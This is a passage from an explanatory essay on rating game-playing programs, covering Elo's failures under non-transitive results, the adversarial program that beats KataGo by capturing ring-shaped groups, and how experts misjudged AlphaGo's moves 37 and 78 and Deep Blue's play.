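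Strong players commonly estimate that a top professional needs two or three stones for an even game against the best programs, but no long series of serious games has tested this. The estimate is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero's 1,667-point lead over Lee Sedol. That lead would equal about seven stones at KGS's 230 points per stone, or between four and five at the 373 points per stone that separated Master from AlphaGo Lee. Either a stone is worth far more rating points at this level, or self-play exaggerated the rating gap, or both. Measuring how much each contributes would require a professional to play many handicap games against AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind never released.

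## Does a higher rating mean an engine beats every weaker player?

Ratings rank players in a single order, so if A is rated above B and B above C, the formula makes A the favourite against both. Actual results don't always fit that order. In DeepMind's 2016 tournament, a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70 per cent of its games against a version with a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version won every game against another Go program, Zen, but Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value version.

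No three ratings can represent this, because the value version would have to be rated above the policy version, the policy version above Zen, and Zen above the value version. This pattern is called non-transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Its three moves would all get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even score between any two of them.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) fitted Elo ratings to eight programs from the tournament, including these three. It also fitted a model that gives each program two extra numbers.

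| Pairing | Actual score | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The extended model splits results into a part that ratings can represent and a part that they can't. Suppose A scores 85 per cent against B, B scores 76 per cent against C, and C scores 64 per cent against A. Those scores correspond to leads of 300, 200 and 100 points. Each player's rating is its average lead over everyone in the pool, counting zero for itself. A gets (300 − 100 + 0)/3, or 67, while B and C both get −33.

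| Pairing | Measured lead | Lead according to the ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B over C | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| C over A | 100 | −100 | 200 |

The ratings give the transitive part of the results. The remainder is the cyclic part, an equal advantage for each player over the next one round the loop. Here the ratings predict that A will score 64 per cent against C, when in fact C scores 64 per cent against A. (Ordo, which matches total scores instead of averaging leads, would put A 77 points above C instead of 100, but it would still pick the wrong favourite.)

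Ratings can predict every score correctly only if the leads around every loop of three players add up to zero. In this example they add up to 600. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives the number of independent ways results can be cyclic as (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 for m players. A list of 100 engines has 4,950 pairings. Ratings supply 99 independent differences, and the other 4,851 quantities, which measure cyclic results, are all zero in the Elo model.

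Balduzzi's extended model gives each player a rating r and two further numbers, x and y. The predicted lead of player i over player j is then

r_i − r_j + x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j

The sum of the last two terms changes sign when the players swap places, as a lead should. These terms can represent a cycle if the players' x and y coordinates lie around a circle. A model with more numbers per player will nearly always fit known results better, so the close match in the table doesn't show how well it would predict new games.

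Elo can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle, as *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) points out. Suppose A scores 55 per cent against B and 60 per cent against C, while B scores 99 per cent against C. A beats both opponents, but over 100 games per pairing B collects 144 points and A collects 115, so B gets the higher rating. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that this kind of problem is more common in real games than cycles are. Players can be ranked consistently, but the formula also requires the first player's lead over the third, in rating points, to equal the first's lead over the second plus the second's lead over the third, and the actual leads don't fit that rule.

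### Duplicate entrants

When results contain cycles, ratings also depend on which other engines have entered. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 99 per cent, or a lead of about 800 points. All three get the same rating. If an identical copy of C is added, B gains an opponent it nearly always beats, and A gains one it nearly always loses to. Averaging the leads then puts B at +200 and A at −200, which implies that B should score 91 per cent against A, but its actual score is still 1 per cent. If every pair played equally often, Ordo's method would put B about 180 points ahead of A instead of 400.

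Engine lists contain many near-duplicates. CCRL, for example, enters each stable version of an engine as a separate player. These near-duplicates don't distort the ratings if the results are purely transitive, because the same ratings then fit all the games. The more cyclic the results are, the more the ratings depend on which engines are entered.

Balduzzi's remedy, Nash averaging, finds a mixture of players that no opponent can beat on average, then rates everyone by their results against it. In the example, the mixture is one third each of A, B and C. When the copy of C is added, the two Cs split C's third, and all the ratings stay equal. But if one engine beats all the others, the mixture consists of that engine alone. Everyone's rating then depends on games against the leader, which weak engines would almost always lose. A small change in the results can also change the mixture abruptly.

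### Where in the range of skill do cycles occur?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that cycles mostly involve mediocre players. If so, they would hardly matter for superhuman engines. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. The top is widest in the middle, where players have many styles that counter one another. Near the highest skill levels, few styles survive, and the better player usually wins.

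"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but these strategies are artificial. Each one uses its early moves as a code to identify itself, reads the opponent's code, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof is little evidence of cycles among serious players.

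The experiments are more relevant. For most of the games, the researchers generated about 1,000 players by varying the search depth and random seed, including some designed to lose. They found the expected shape in all the real games they tested, but they used a 3×3 board for Go, and even there some cycling remained among the strongest players.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over a billion games from two chess servers and sampled 120,000 a month from the larger one, Lichess. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess.

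The chess result is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by narrow rating range and treated each group as one player, which averages away the differences in style that would cause cycles between individuals. When two groups had no games against each other, the researchers used Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle. Missing games are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so the method may have created part of the narrowing. The study also included no players of superhuman strength.

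### A novice-level program that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a cycle that included the superhuman program KataGo. They trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This opponent could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacking program started from a random network much smaller than KataGo's and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let the attacker query that network but not use its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

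Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. It reached positions where KataGo passed too early and lost under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while a pass might still affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the modified KataGo, using about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training had used.

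The table shows the second attacker's results against the original KataGo, without the passing rule. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so the number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. The attacker used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
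| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimated its rating at around 4500 on the Go Ratings scale, where the top human was rated 3845. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. In five positions from games the attacker had won, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

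The attacker wins by capturing one large group. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encloses the ring from outside while giving up most of the board.

In one game the paper analyses, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

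David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge groups of stones that form a ring. The researchers tested this by changing one or two stones to break the ring. The change hardly affected the score or the best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions with and without the ring very differently.

The attacker is weak against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. It played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, well below the old program GNU Go, which plays there at 10 to 11 kyu. So KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

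No single rating fits the attacker's results. Its 97.3 per cent score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 623 points, which would give it a rating above 5100, but its results against people would place it below GNU Go, which DeepMind rated at 431 on a similar scale.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned its plan. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by other people. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other players used the same plan against Fine Art, ELF OpenGo and Sai.

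The attacking program did worse against opponents it had not trained on. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even so, a 17-kyu player would normally win no games against either engine.

Wang and colleagues argue that their result contradicts the idea that game outcomes become almost purely transitive at high skill. The spinning-top experiments sampled players that an ordinary search produces, and such a sample is unlikely to include an opponent designed to exploit one program.

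### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits, and 17.5 per cent when KataGo used 100,000 visits.

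In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because they suspected that the convolutional design might make rings hard to judge. A convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

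| Defence | Visits per move | Games lost to a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four still lost to attacks on rings. At 512 visits, the December 2023 version also lost 91 per cent of its games to a different attack. In that attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

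The defences did make attacks harder. The original KataGo lost 82 per cent of its games even with a million visits, so the losses of 56 and 42 per cent with far less search are an improvement. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers. Another attacker, trained against this defender from an early starting point, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

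Each defence worked against the attacks used in training but not against new variations, such as a larger ring or a different shape inside it. A human who understands the danger has little trouble with any of these variations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring. They suggest training against more varied opponents, which would also make the resulting ratings more informative.

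### Is average strength enough?

One could argue that a rating is meant only to measure average strength, and that games like these are rare. People had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. If one opponent in a thousand used the ring plan, KataGo's average score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on most rating lists. Its rating would still predict its results against ordinary opponents.

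This is a good defence of the rating as a forecast for a fixed set of opponents. But the plan is rare only if opponents choose not to use it, and anyone who has learned it can use it in every game. A rating from past games can't predict results against people who have changed their play to exploit a weakness.

Researchers therefore measure exploitability separately. It is the amount a player would lose, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beating it. Nobody can calculate this for full-size Go, so a successful attack only shows the minimum amount by which a program can be exploited.

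Two programs can have nearly equal ratings but very different weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that closely matched programs for a digital card game differed by 28 points, apparently percentage points, against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run for each defence, so the exact difference is uncertain.

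### Is there anything similar in chess?

Wang and colleagues left other games to future research and acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Chess results depend on the type of opponent. A DeepMind network that plays chess without search earned a Lichess rating almost 600 points higher against humans than against bots, though the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

In a discussion that De Billoëz started, Peter Berger described Crafty drawing with Stockfish and Leela, which also hints that a higher-rated engine doesn't always beat a weaker one. His account is an informal report rather than a controlled test.

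Berger's figure of one draw in about ten games gives Crafty a 5 per cent score, which corresponds to a rating gap of 511 points. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker engine should draw only about one game in 160. If his figure is typical, a list that places Crafty much more than 500 points below Stockfish underestimates how often Crafty draws from this position.

Crafty's draws fit the simpler problem of leads that don't add up along a chain, rather than a cycle, because Crafty doesn't outscore Stockfish. Crafty may lose nearly every game to somewhat stronger engines, and those engines may lose to Stockfish, yet Crafty may still draw with Stockfish more often than the formula predicts. Some starting positions may be safe enough for a much weaker player to draw from them, which is John Kominek's explanation for the limited rating gaps between recent Stockfish versions. Playing the same engines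 from unbalanced openings would test this, since Crafty should then draw far less often when it has the worse side.

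## How did expert commentators misread superhuman moves?

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, professional players explained the games live. Michael Redmond, who held 9 dan, the highest professional rank, commentated in English for DeepMind with Chris Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. Kim Myungwan, another 9-dan professional, also commentated in English, with Andrew Jackson on the American Go Association's channel, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

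Most professionals had expected Lee to win. In University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls that professionals studied the program's October 2015 games against Fan Hui and gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of winning each game against Lee. Even at 10 per cent a game, AlphaGo would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of winning the match, which it won 4–1.

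The forecast was badly wrong, but the professionals may have judged the October games accurately. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* notes that this early version of AlphaGo made mistakes and often chose solid, conservative moves that look inefficient by today's standards. People outside DeepMind couldn't see how much the program had improved in the five months after those games.

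### Move 37

In game 2, on 10 March, AlphaGo played Black. With move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge, claiming territory there. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to Lee's, on the fifth line. A shoulder hit stops the opponent from growing towards the centre, and the opponent usually replies by extending along the edge.

Players normally make shoulder hits on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. The drawback is that the opponent secures the points between their row of stones and the edge. Each stone in a row on the third line secures two points, and each stone in a row on the fourth line secures three, so a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent 50% more territory. In return, Black gains influence over the centre, which is hard to enclose and may never become territory.

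Regan watched the game and described the moment in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* before the match ended. At first, the move looked to him like a beginner's, one that let White firm up the whole right side. Lee defended further up the board instead of firming up that side, and by the closing phase Black had pushed White back to the second line on part of it.

According to Regan, Redmond took the move for a transmission error and suggested that a black move lower down would have been more normal. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo*, contains other reactions. One voice says "I thought it was a mistake," and another explains that players don't normally make a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Somebody calls the move exciting and original, and somebody else can't yet tell whether it is good or bad. The film cuts between several broadcasts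 and the transcript doesn't name the speakers, so it isn't a reliable record of who said what, or in what order.

These remarks are milder than the usual account. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, an article for the match's tenth anniversary, writes that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake. "Mistake" can mean either that somebody put the stone in the wrong place or that the program chose a bad move. Redmond apparently first thought that somebody had misplaced the stone, so he was not judging the move's quality. According to the film's narration, commentators almost unanimously said that no human would have chosen the move, which was probably true as a statement about how humans play.

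Fan Hui, who was refereeing the match and had been advising DeepMind, gave the clearest unfavourable verdict. In the film he describes his shock and says that humans would never play the move because it is "just bad". He then says that his view changed as he kept looking at it, until he saw a stone that linked all of Black's earlier stones into a network. The film was edited after the match, so it is unclear how much his view changed before he knew the result.

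Other professionals may have been harsher. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a user passed on comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and put it at the level of a 4- or 5-dan professional. The user didn't know whether this move was the shoulder hit.

Lee was away from the board, smoking, when AlphaGo played the move. According to the film, he then thought for more than 12 minutes, when one or two would be normal. Regan gives a higher figure, over 15 of Lee's remaining 95 minutes, perhaps because Lee's clock was running before he came back. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, quotes Lee as later saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative.

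### What did "one in 10,000" measure?

DeepMind's David Silver looked up the move in the program's data and reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. The figure came from the policy network, which suggests moves. Maddison explains that DeepMind trained this network to imitate human experts. The training games came from strong amateurs.

The figure is a network's estimate of how likely such a player was to choose that point in that position. It did not come from asking 10,000 players or searching 10,000 games for similar positions, and it does not measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo itself was to choose it.

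A probability this low is not unusual either. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board were empty. If the network had given ten plausible moves a combined probability of 99 per cent, the other 315 would have shared the remaining 1 per cent, an average of one in 31,500 each. Move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo chose a point with such a low probability.

The one-in-10,000 estimate may also have been inaccurate. Silver and colleagues had reported in 2016 that their network picked the human's actual move 57 per cent of the time. This shows that it predicted common moves well, but checking whether moves it rated at one in 10,000 were really that rare would take a very large number of such predictions.

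AlphaGo could choose the move anyway because the policy network only guides its search. At each step, the search examines the candidate with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Before the search has tried either move, one with a probability of 30 per cent gets a bonus 3,000 times as large as one with a probability of one in 10,000. As the search keeps trying the more probable moves, their bonuses shrink, and it may try an unlikely one. If that move's evaluations are higher, the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

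Redmond described this fairly well the next day in his recap of the first two games for the American Go E-Journal. He said the move had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search until analysis of the variations promoted it, but added that he still didn't really understand the mechanics.

### Did move 37 win the game?

Hassabis writes that the move "proved to be decisive" because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Regan had written during the match that the move did not win the game, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards.

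In one sense no good move can win a game. If the value of a position is the result with best play from both sides, the player to move can only preserve that value or throw some of it away. A lead has to come from the opponent's errors. The practical question is therefore where Lee went wrong, and witnesses disagreed about it:

- Redmond thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when a few slack moves let AlphaGo build up an advantage almost unnoticed.
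- Kim, according to a forum user who joined the broadcast around move 150, saw no mistakes by Lee except perhaps one missed chance to start a fight.
- Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident from the midway point, although the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead (American Go E-Journal).
- Lee said that he never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues*.

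None of these accounts dates AlphaGo's lead to move 37, which came almost 70 moves before the midpoint of the 211-move game. When an interviewer asked Maddison why AlphaGo had lost the fourth game, he said it is generally quite difficult to tell which moves in Go are decisive.

The claim about foresight is doubtful too. In a scene from game 1, DeepMind's staff say that AlphaGo typically looked 50 or 60 moves ahead, so its search probably didn't reach a position a hundred moves away. Its value network could have learned that stones in such places tend to be useful later, which would be good general judgement rather than foresight about this particular game.

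The move may have helped indirectly, by using up Lee's time. He spent 12 or 15 minutes on his reply, and he had to play the last quarter of the game at one minute a move. Regan thought he seemed to stumble then for lack of time. The extra minutes would have been useful, but nobody can say whether they would have changed the result.

Later engine analysis supports the view that move 37 was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would first have exchanged a pair of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. This is strong evidence against Fan Hui's first impression, but it doesn't show how much worse the ordinary alternatives were. KataGo's agreement is not entirely independent evidence, because KataGo also learned through self-play and uses a similar search, and it can make mistakes. *Analyzing KataGo*, a University of Alberta thesis, tested it against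 an exact solver in endgame positions with known solutions, and KataGo succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time.

Professionals changed their minds about more than this one move. Google DeepMind (2017) quotes the 9-dan professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that no move was impossible any more. DeepMind was promoting its next match at the time, but KataGo's later agreement suggests that professionals had reason to reconsider moves they would once have rejected.

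### Move 78

Google and Lee marked the match's tenth anniversary together in Seoul in April 2026. Nam (2026) writes in *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match* that people remember the match for Lee's dramatic victory in the fourth game. That victory is famous for another single move.

On 13 March, AlphaGo played Black again and held a strong position for the first half of the game, with a large framework in the centre. In the film, commentators say they can't find a good move for White. Lee then thought for a long time and placed a white stone between two black ones, a move called a wedge. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180.

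Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Gu Li called it divine, and it became known as God's Touch.

Uberdude reported the same day, in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), that Kim and another commentator, Haylee, couldn't make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. But he reasoned that Gu Li would hardly have called the move divine unless it worked against the best defence. Another user asked whether the move was godlike or a brilliant bluff.

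KataGo's analysis supports the view that move 78 was a bluff. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the move. Kim and Haylee's scepticism was therefore better founded than Uberdude's trust in Gu Li's reputation.

DeepMind's own staff made a similar mistake after the game. In the film, someone reviewing it argues that if AlphaGo evaluated its position as winning but couldn't convert the win, then the position wasn't winning. This assumes that AlphaGo would always find a winning reply if one existed. If KataGo's analysis is right, there was one and AlphaGo missed it.

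How wrong the praise was depends on what "brilliant" means. If Lee was already losing, no move could save him against perfect play, and his best choice was the move his opponent was most likely to answer wrongly. Move 78 was excellent by that standard. Redmond was also right that it enabled Lee to win, though Lee still needed AlphaGo to make a mistake. Redmond gave some of the credit to Lee's strategy of taking territory early, letting AlphaGo build a large framework and then invading it late (American Go E-Journal).

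The policy network gave move 78 a probability of 0.007 per cent, or about one in 14,000. DeepMind's staff rounded this to one in 10,000, the same figure as for move 37. KataGo would have played move 37 and could have refuted move 78, so the probability evidently didn't indicate whether a move was sound.

### Moves that looked slack

Commentators also criticised AlphaGo for slack moves, which seem to gain less than other available moves. DeepMind's Thore Graepel explained on the game 2 broadcast that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, not its margin, so such a move might be a sign that the program estimated it was well ahead.

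Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two candidate moves. One gains ten points but leaves a complicated fight, and wins 95 per cent of the time. The other gives up five points to settle the position, and wins 98 per cent of the time. AlphaGo would choose the second, because it cuts the risk of losing from 5 per cent to 2. A commentator who is counting territory would think this a mistake, because the move is 15 points worse than the alternative.

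The commentator may count the points correctly but err in using them to estimate the chance of winning. This usually works between humans, because a bigger lead leaves more room for later mistakes. It works badly for a player who makes few mistakes late in the game and can judge precisely how small a lead is safe.

Some of AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins were by small margins, according to the results on the game archive page *AlphaGo*. Opponents resigned in 45 of the games and lost on time in one. In the 14 that were played to the end and scored, Master's median margin was 2.5 points and its largest was 7.5. These games were closer than the rest because opponents who were far behind tended to resign. Still, someone who saw only the scores could easily have thought Master had barely won them.

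An even clearer example came in May 2017, when AlphaGo played a team of five Chinese professionals. Near the end of the game, the team played a tricky move that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo conceded much more than that and still won.

The same aim can produce strange moves when a program is losing. If every sensible move leads to a narrow defeat, a move that works only if the opponent blunders may offer the best chance of winning, even if it loses points. This may explain some of AlphaGo's play late in game 4. In the film, its estimated chance of winning falls to about 45 per cent and later to 18 per cent, shortly before it resigns. But this can't explain its mistake at move 79, when it still estimated that it was ahead.

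Strong programs don't have to play this way. KataGo tries to increase its score as a secondary aim, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. This makes it better at handicap games and more useful for analysis, since it can show how many points a safe move loses.

Viewers who accept Graepel's explanation that a program's slack moves may be deliberate can also easily stop noticing its real mistakes. In game 5, one commentator says that AlphaGo has no reason to play a certain move and that it might even lose a point. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was about 91 per cent soon afterwards. The move may have been harmless, but the fact that AlphaGo ignores the margin of victory doesn't make a pointless move useful.

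Commentators misjudged leads as well as moves. Towards the end of game 1, Redmond said the game was still very close, while Hassabis, who knew AlphaGo's evaluation, was shaking his head (Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*). Redmond probably underestimated AlphaGo's lead in points as well as its chance of winning, which can be very high even when the score is close. When commentators on another broadcast counted the final position, they were shocked to find AlphaGo far ahead.

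### Deep Blue's misread moves

Nineteen years earlier, Kasparov seems to have made the opposite error, reading too much into a machine's moves. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing when it made a rook move with no obvious purpose on move 44. Its team resigned a move later. According to the statistician Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and his helpers studied the more natural alternative, found that it lost to a very long forced sequence, and concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated the whole sequence.

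Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had prevented the program from selecting a move, so it had played one at random.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made quiet moves that left Kasparov with no active play. He eventually resigned. Analysts soon found that Deep Blue's last move had apparently allowed him to force a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent can't escape. Kasparov evidently trusted that a machine that calculated so well wouldn't overlook a draw, so he didn't look hard enough for one himself.

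Silver suggests that the random move in the first game gave Kasparov an exaggerated idea of Deep Blue's powers, which contributed to his resignation in the second. Campbell worked on the program and was in a position to know about the bug, although he was speaking 15 years later. The account of what Kasparov's team concluded from the move is less certain because it rests on recollections of a private conversation. Silver's explanation of the resignation is a guess about Kasparov's state of mind.

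A simpler explanation for the resignation is that the quiet moves of the second game were impressive enough to shake Kasparov, who had won the first, without any help from a bug. They led him to suspect that humans had intervened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was in awe of the machine's calculation. Regan estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form in the match. That is consistent with a loss of confidence, but six games can't show what caused the drop.

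### Three kinds of error

The best examples of experts calling good moves bad are Fan Hui's first verdict on move 37 and the complaints about moves that gave up points safely. In both cases, the experts applied a rule that works well in games between humans. They correctly described what the move gave away but undervalued what it gained.

If Silver's account is accurate, Kasparov's reading of the random rook move is the clearest case of an expert mistaking a bad move for a deep one. Move 78 is a related case, though Lee was human and his move was a good practical choice. AlphaGo's strange moves later in game 4 were nearly misread in the same way. Someone in the film suggests that the program may have a master plan, but DeepMind's staff could see that the program's estimate of its winning chances was falling, while Kasparov had no such estimate to check in 1997.

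Other verdicts changed only when the result was known or almost known. In the film's scenes from game 1, a commentator calls one of AlphaGo's moves a clear mistake. After a count shows AlphaGo ahead, someone says the move had only looked like a mistake. Throughout game 5, DeepMind's team worried that AlphaGo was misjudging the position. After it won, they concluded that none of them knew Go well enough to judge. One commentator said the strange moves should make people doubt their own judgement.

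Winning is weak evidence that any particular move was good. Suppose AlphaGo wins 95 per cent of its games when it makes no serious mistake and 80 per cent when it makes one. A commentator who is 80 per cent sure that a move was a serious mistake then sees AlphaGo win. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it was a mistake fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × 0.80 / 0.95 = 3.4 to 1

The commentator should still be 77 per cent sure. They would need a specific reason to drop the criticism entirely, such as a variation showing why the move worked. One commentator quoted in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* said after game 5 that AlphaGo made what looked like a mistake at move 48 and then played very well, but did not suggest that the win had made the move good.

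In September 2016, DeepMind published analyses of all five games by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, which included AlphaGo's own assessments from during the games (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, 2016). These assessments gave the analysts much better information than the result alone. But if an analyst changes a verdict after seeing AlphaGo's assessment, the new verdict is not independent evidence that AlphaGo was right.

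### How often were the commentators right?

AlphaGo made 517 moves in its five games against Lee, but the well-known stories concern only a few of them. People retell commentators' spectacularly wrong judgements and rarely mention their correct predictions of ordinary moves.

Commentators also made some correct judgements. AlphaGo's move 102 in game 1 surprised Lee, but Redmond said he had expected it because White had to do something of the kind. In game 4, commentators said several of AlphaGo's moves after the wedge were mistakes, and its estimated chance of winning was falling at the time. In game 5, according to DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, the veteran professional Nie Weiping judged an early position by imagining it without four stones of each colour, which made it easy to see that Black's remaining stones were working inefficiently. He concluded that the position favoured AlphaGo,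 which was playing White.

If commentators had called 20 of the 517 moves mistakes and five of those turned out to be good, their criticism would have been right 75 per cent of the time. If they had criticised only those five, it would always have been wrong. Both cases would produce the same five famous stories. Judging the commentators' accuracy would also require knowing how many real mistakes they didn't criticise, which can't be learned from anecdotes about misjudged brilliant moves.

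A fair count would need a definition of a verdict, set in advance, because a commentator who calls a move "surprising" is not necessarily calling it bad. Many moves are also so obvious that judging them correctly proves little. The count would have to use what the commentators said before they knew the result or saw AlphaGo's evaluation.

A single anecdote about experts rejecting a good move is enough to prove that their rejections are not always reliable. The anecdotes also suggest where to look for more errors, such as moves that break a rule of thumb or give up points for safety. But they can't show how often experts are wrong, or whether the best commentators were much more reliable than average.

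Amateurs have begun checking professional commentary against KataGo, although not systematically. In the forum thread *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, CDavis7M looked up a favourite old move that a professional had called incomprehensible, "a 4-dan idea". The move changed KataGo's evaluation by only 0.2 percentage points. The professional seems to have been much too harsh, but CDavis7M picked the move because it was a favourite, so a random sample of comments might give a different impression.

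## Can engines be judged by their moves instead of their results?

Go players can use an engine such as KataGo to check a professional's comments, and chess researchers have used engines to annotate whole libraries of games. For *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, Acher and Esnault (2016) ran Stockfish 6 on 270 million positions from nearly five million games because they considered the best engines' judgement authoritative. The analysis would have taken one computer about 50 years, so they used more than 200 processor cores for two months.

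Moves also provide far more data than results. Regan (2012) writes in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional might call 50 games in a year a lot. Games in Acher and Esnault's collection averaged 40 moves a side. At that length, a player makes about 2,000 moves in 50 games, or 1,600 excluding the first eight of each game.

Judging programs by their moves is older than superhuman engines. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec chose 24 test positions, half tactical and half strategic, and gave them to players rated from below 1600 to above 2400. Scores ranged from 2 to 21 and rose with rating, so a program's score could be converted into a rating. Belle's score converted to 2150, and its rating from games soon passed 2200 for the first time. But a fixed test becomes too easy as players improve. According to Regan, today's engines solve the tactical half instantly, and Stockfish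 8 needed less than 20 seconds on an old computer for the position that Bratko and Kopec thought hardest.

### Ranking the world champions

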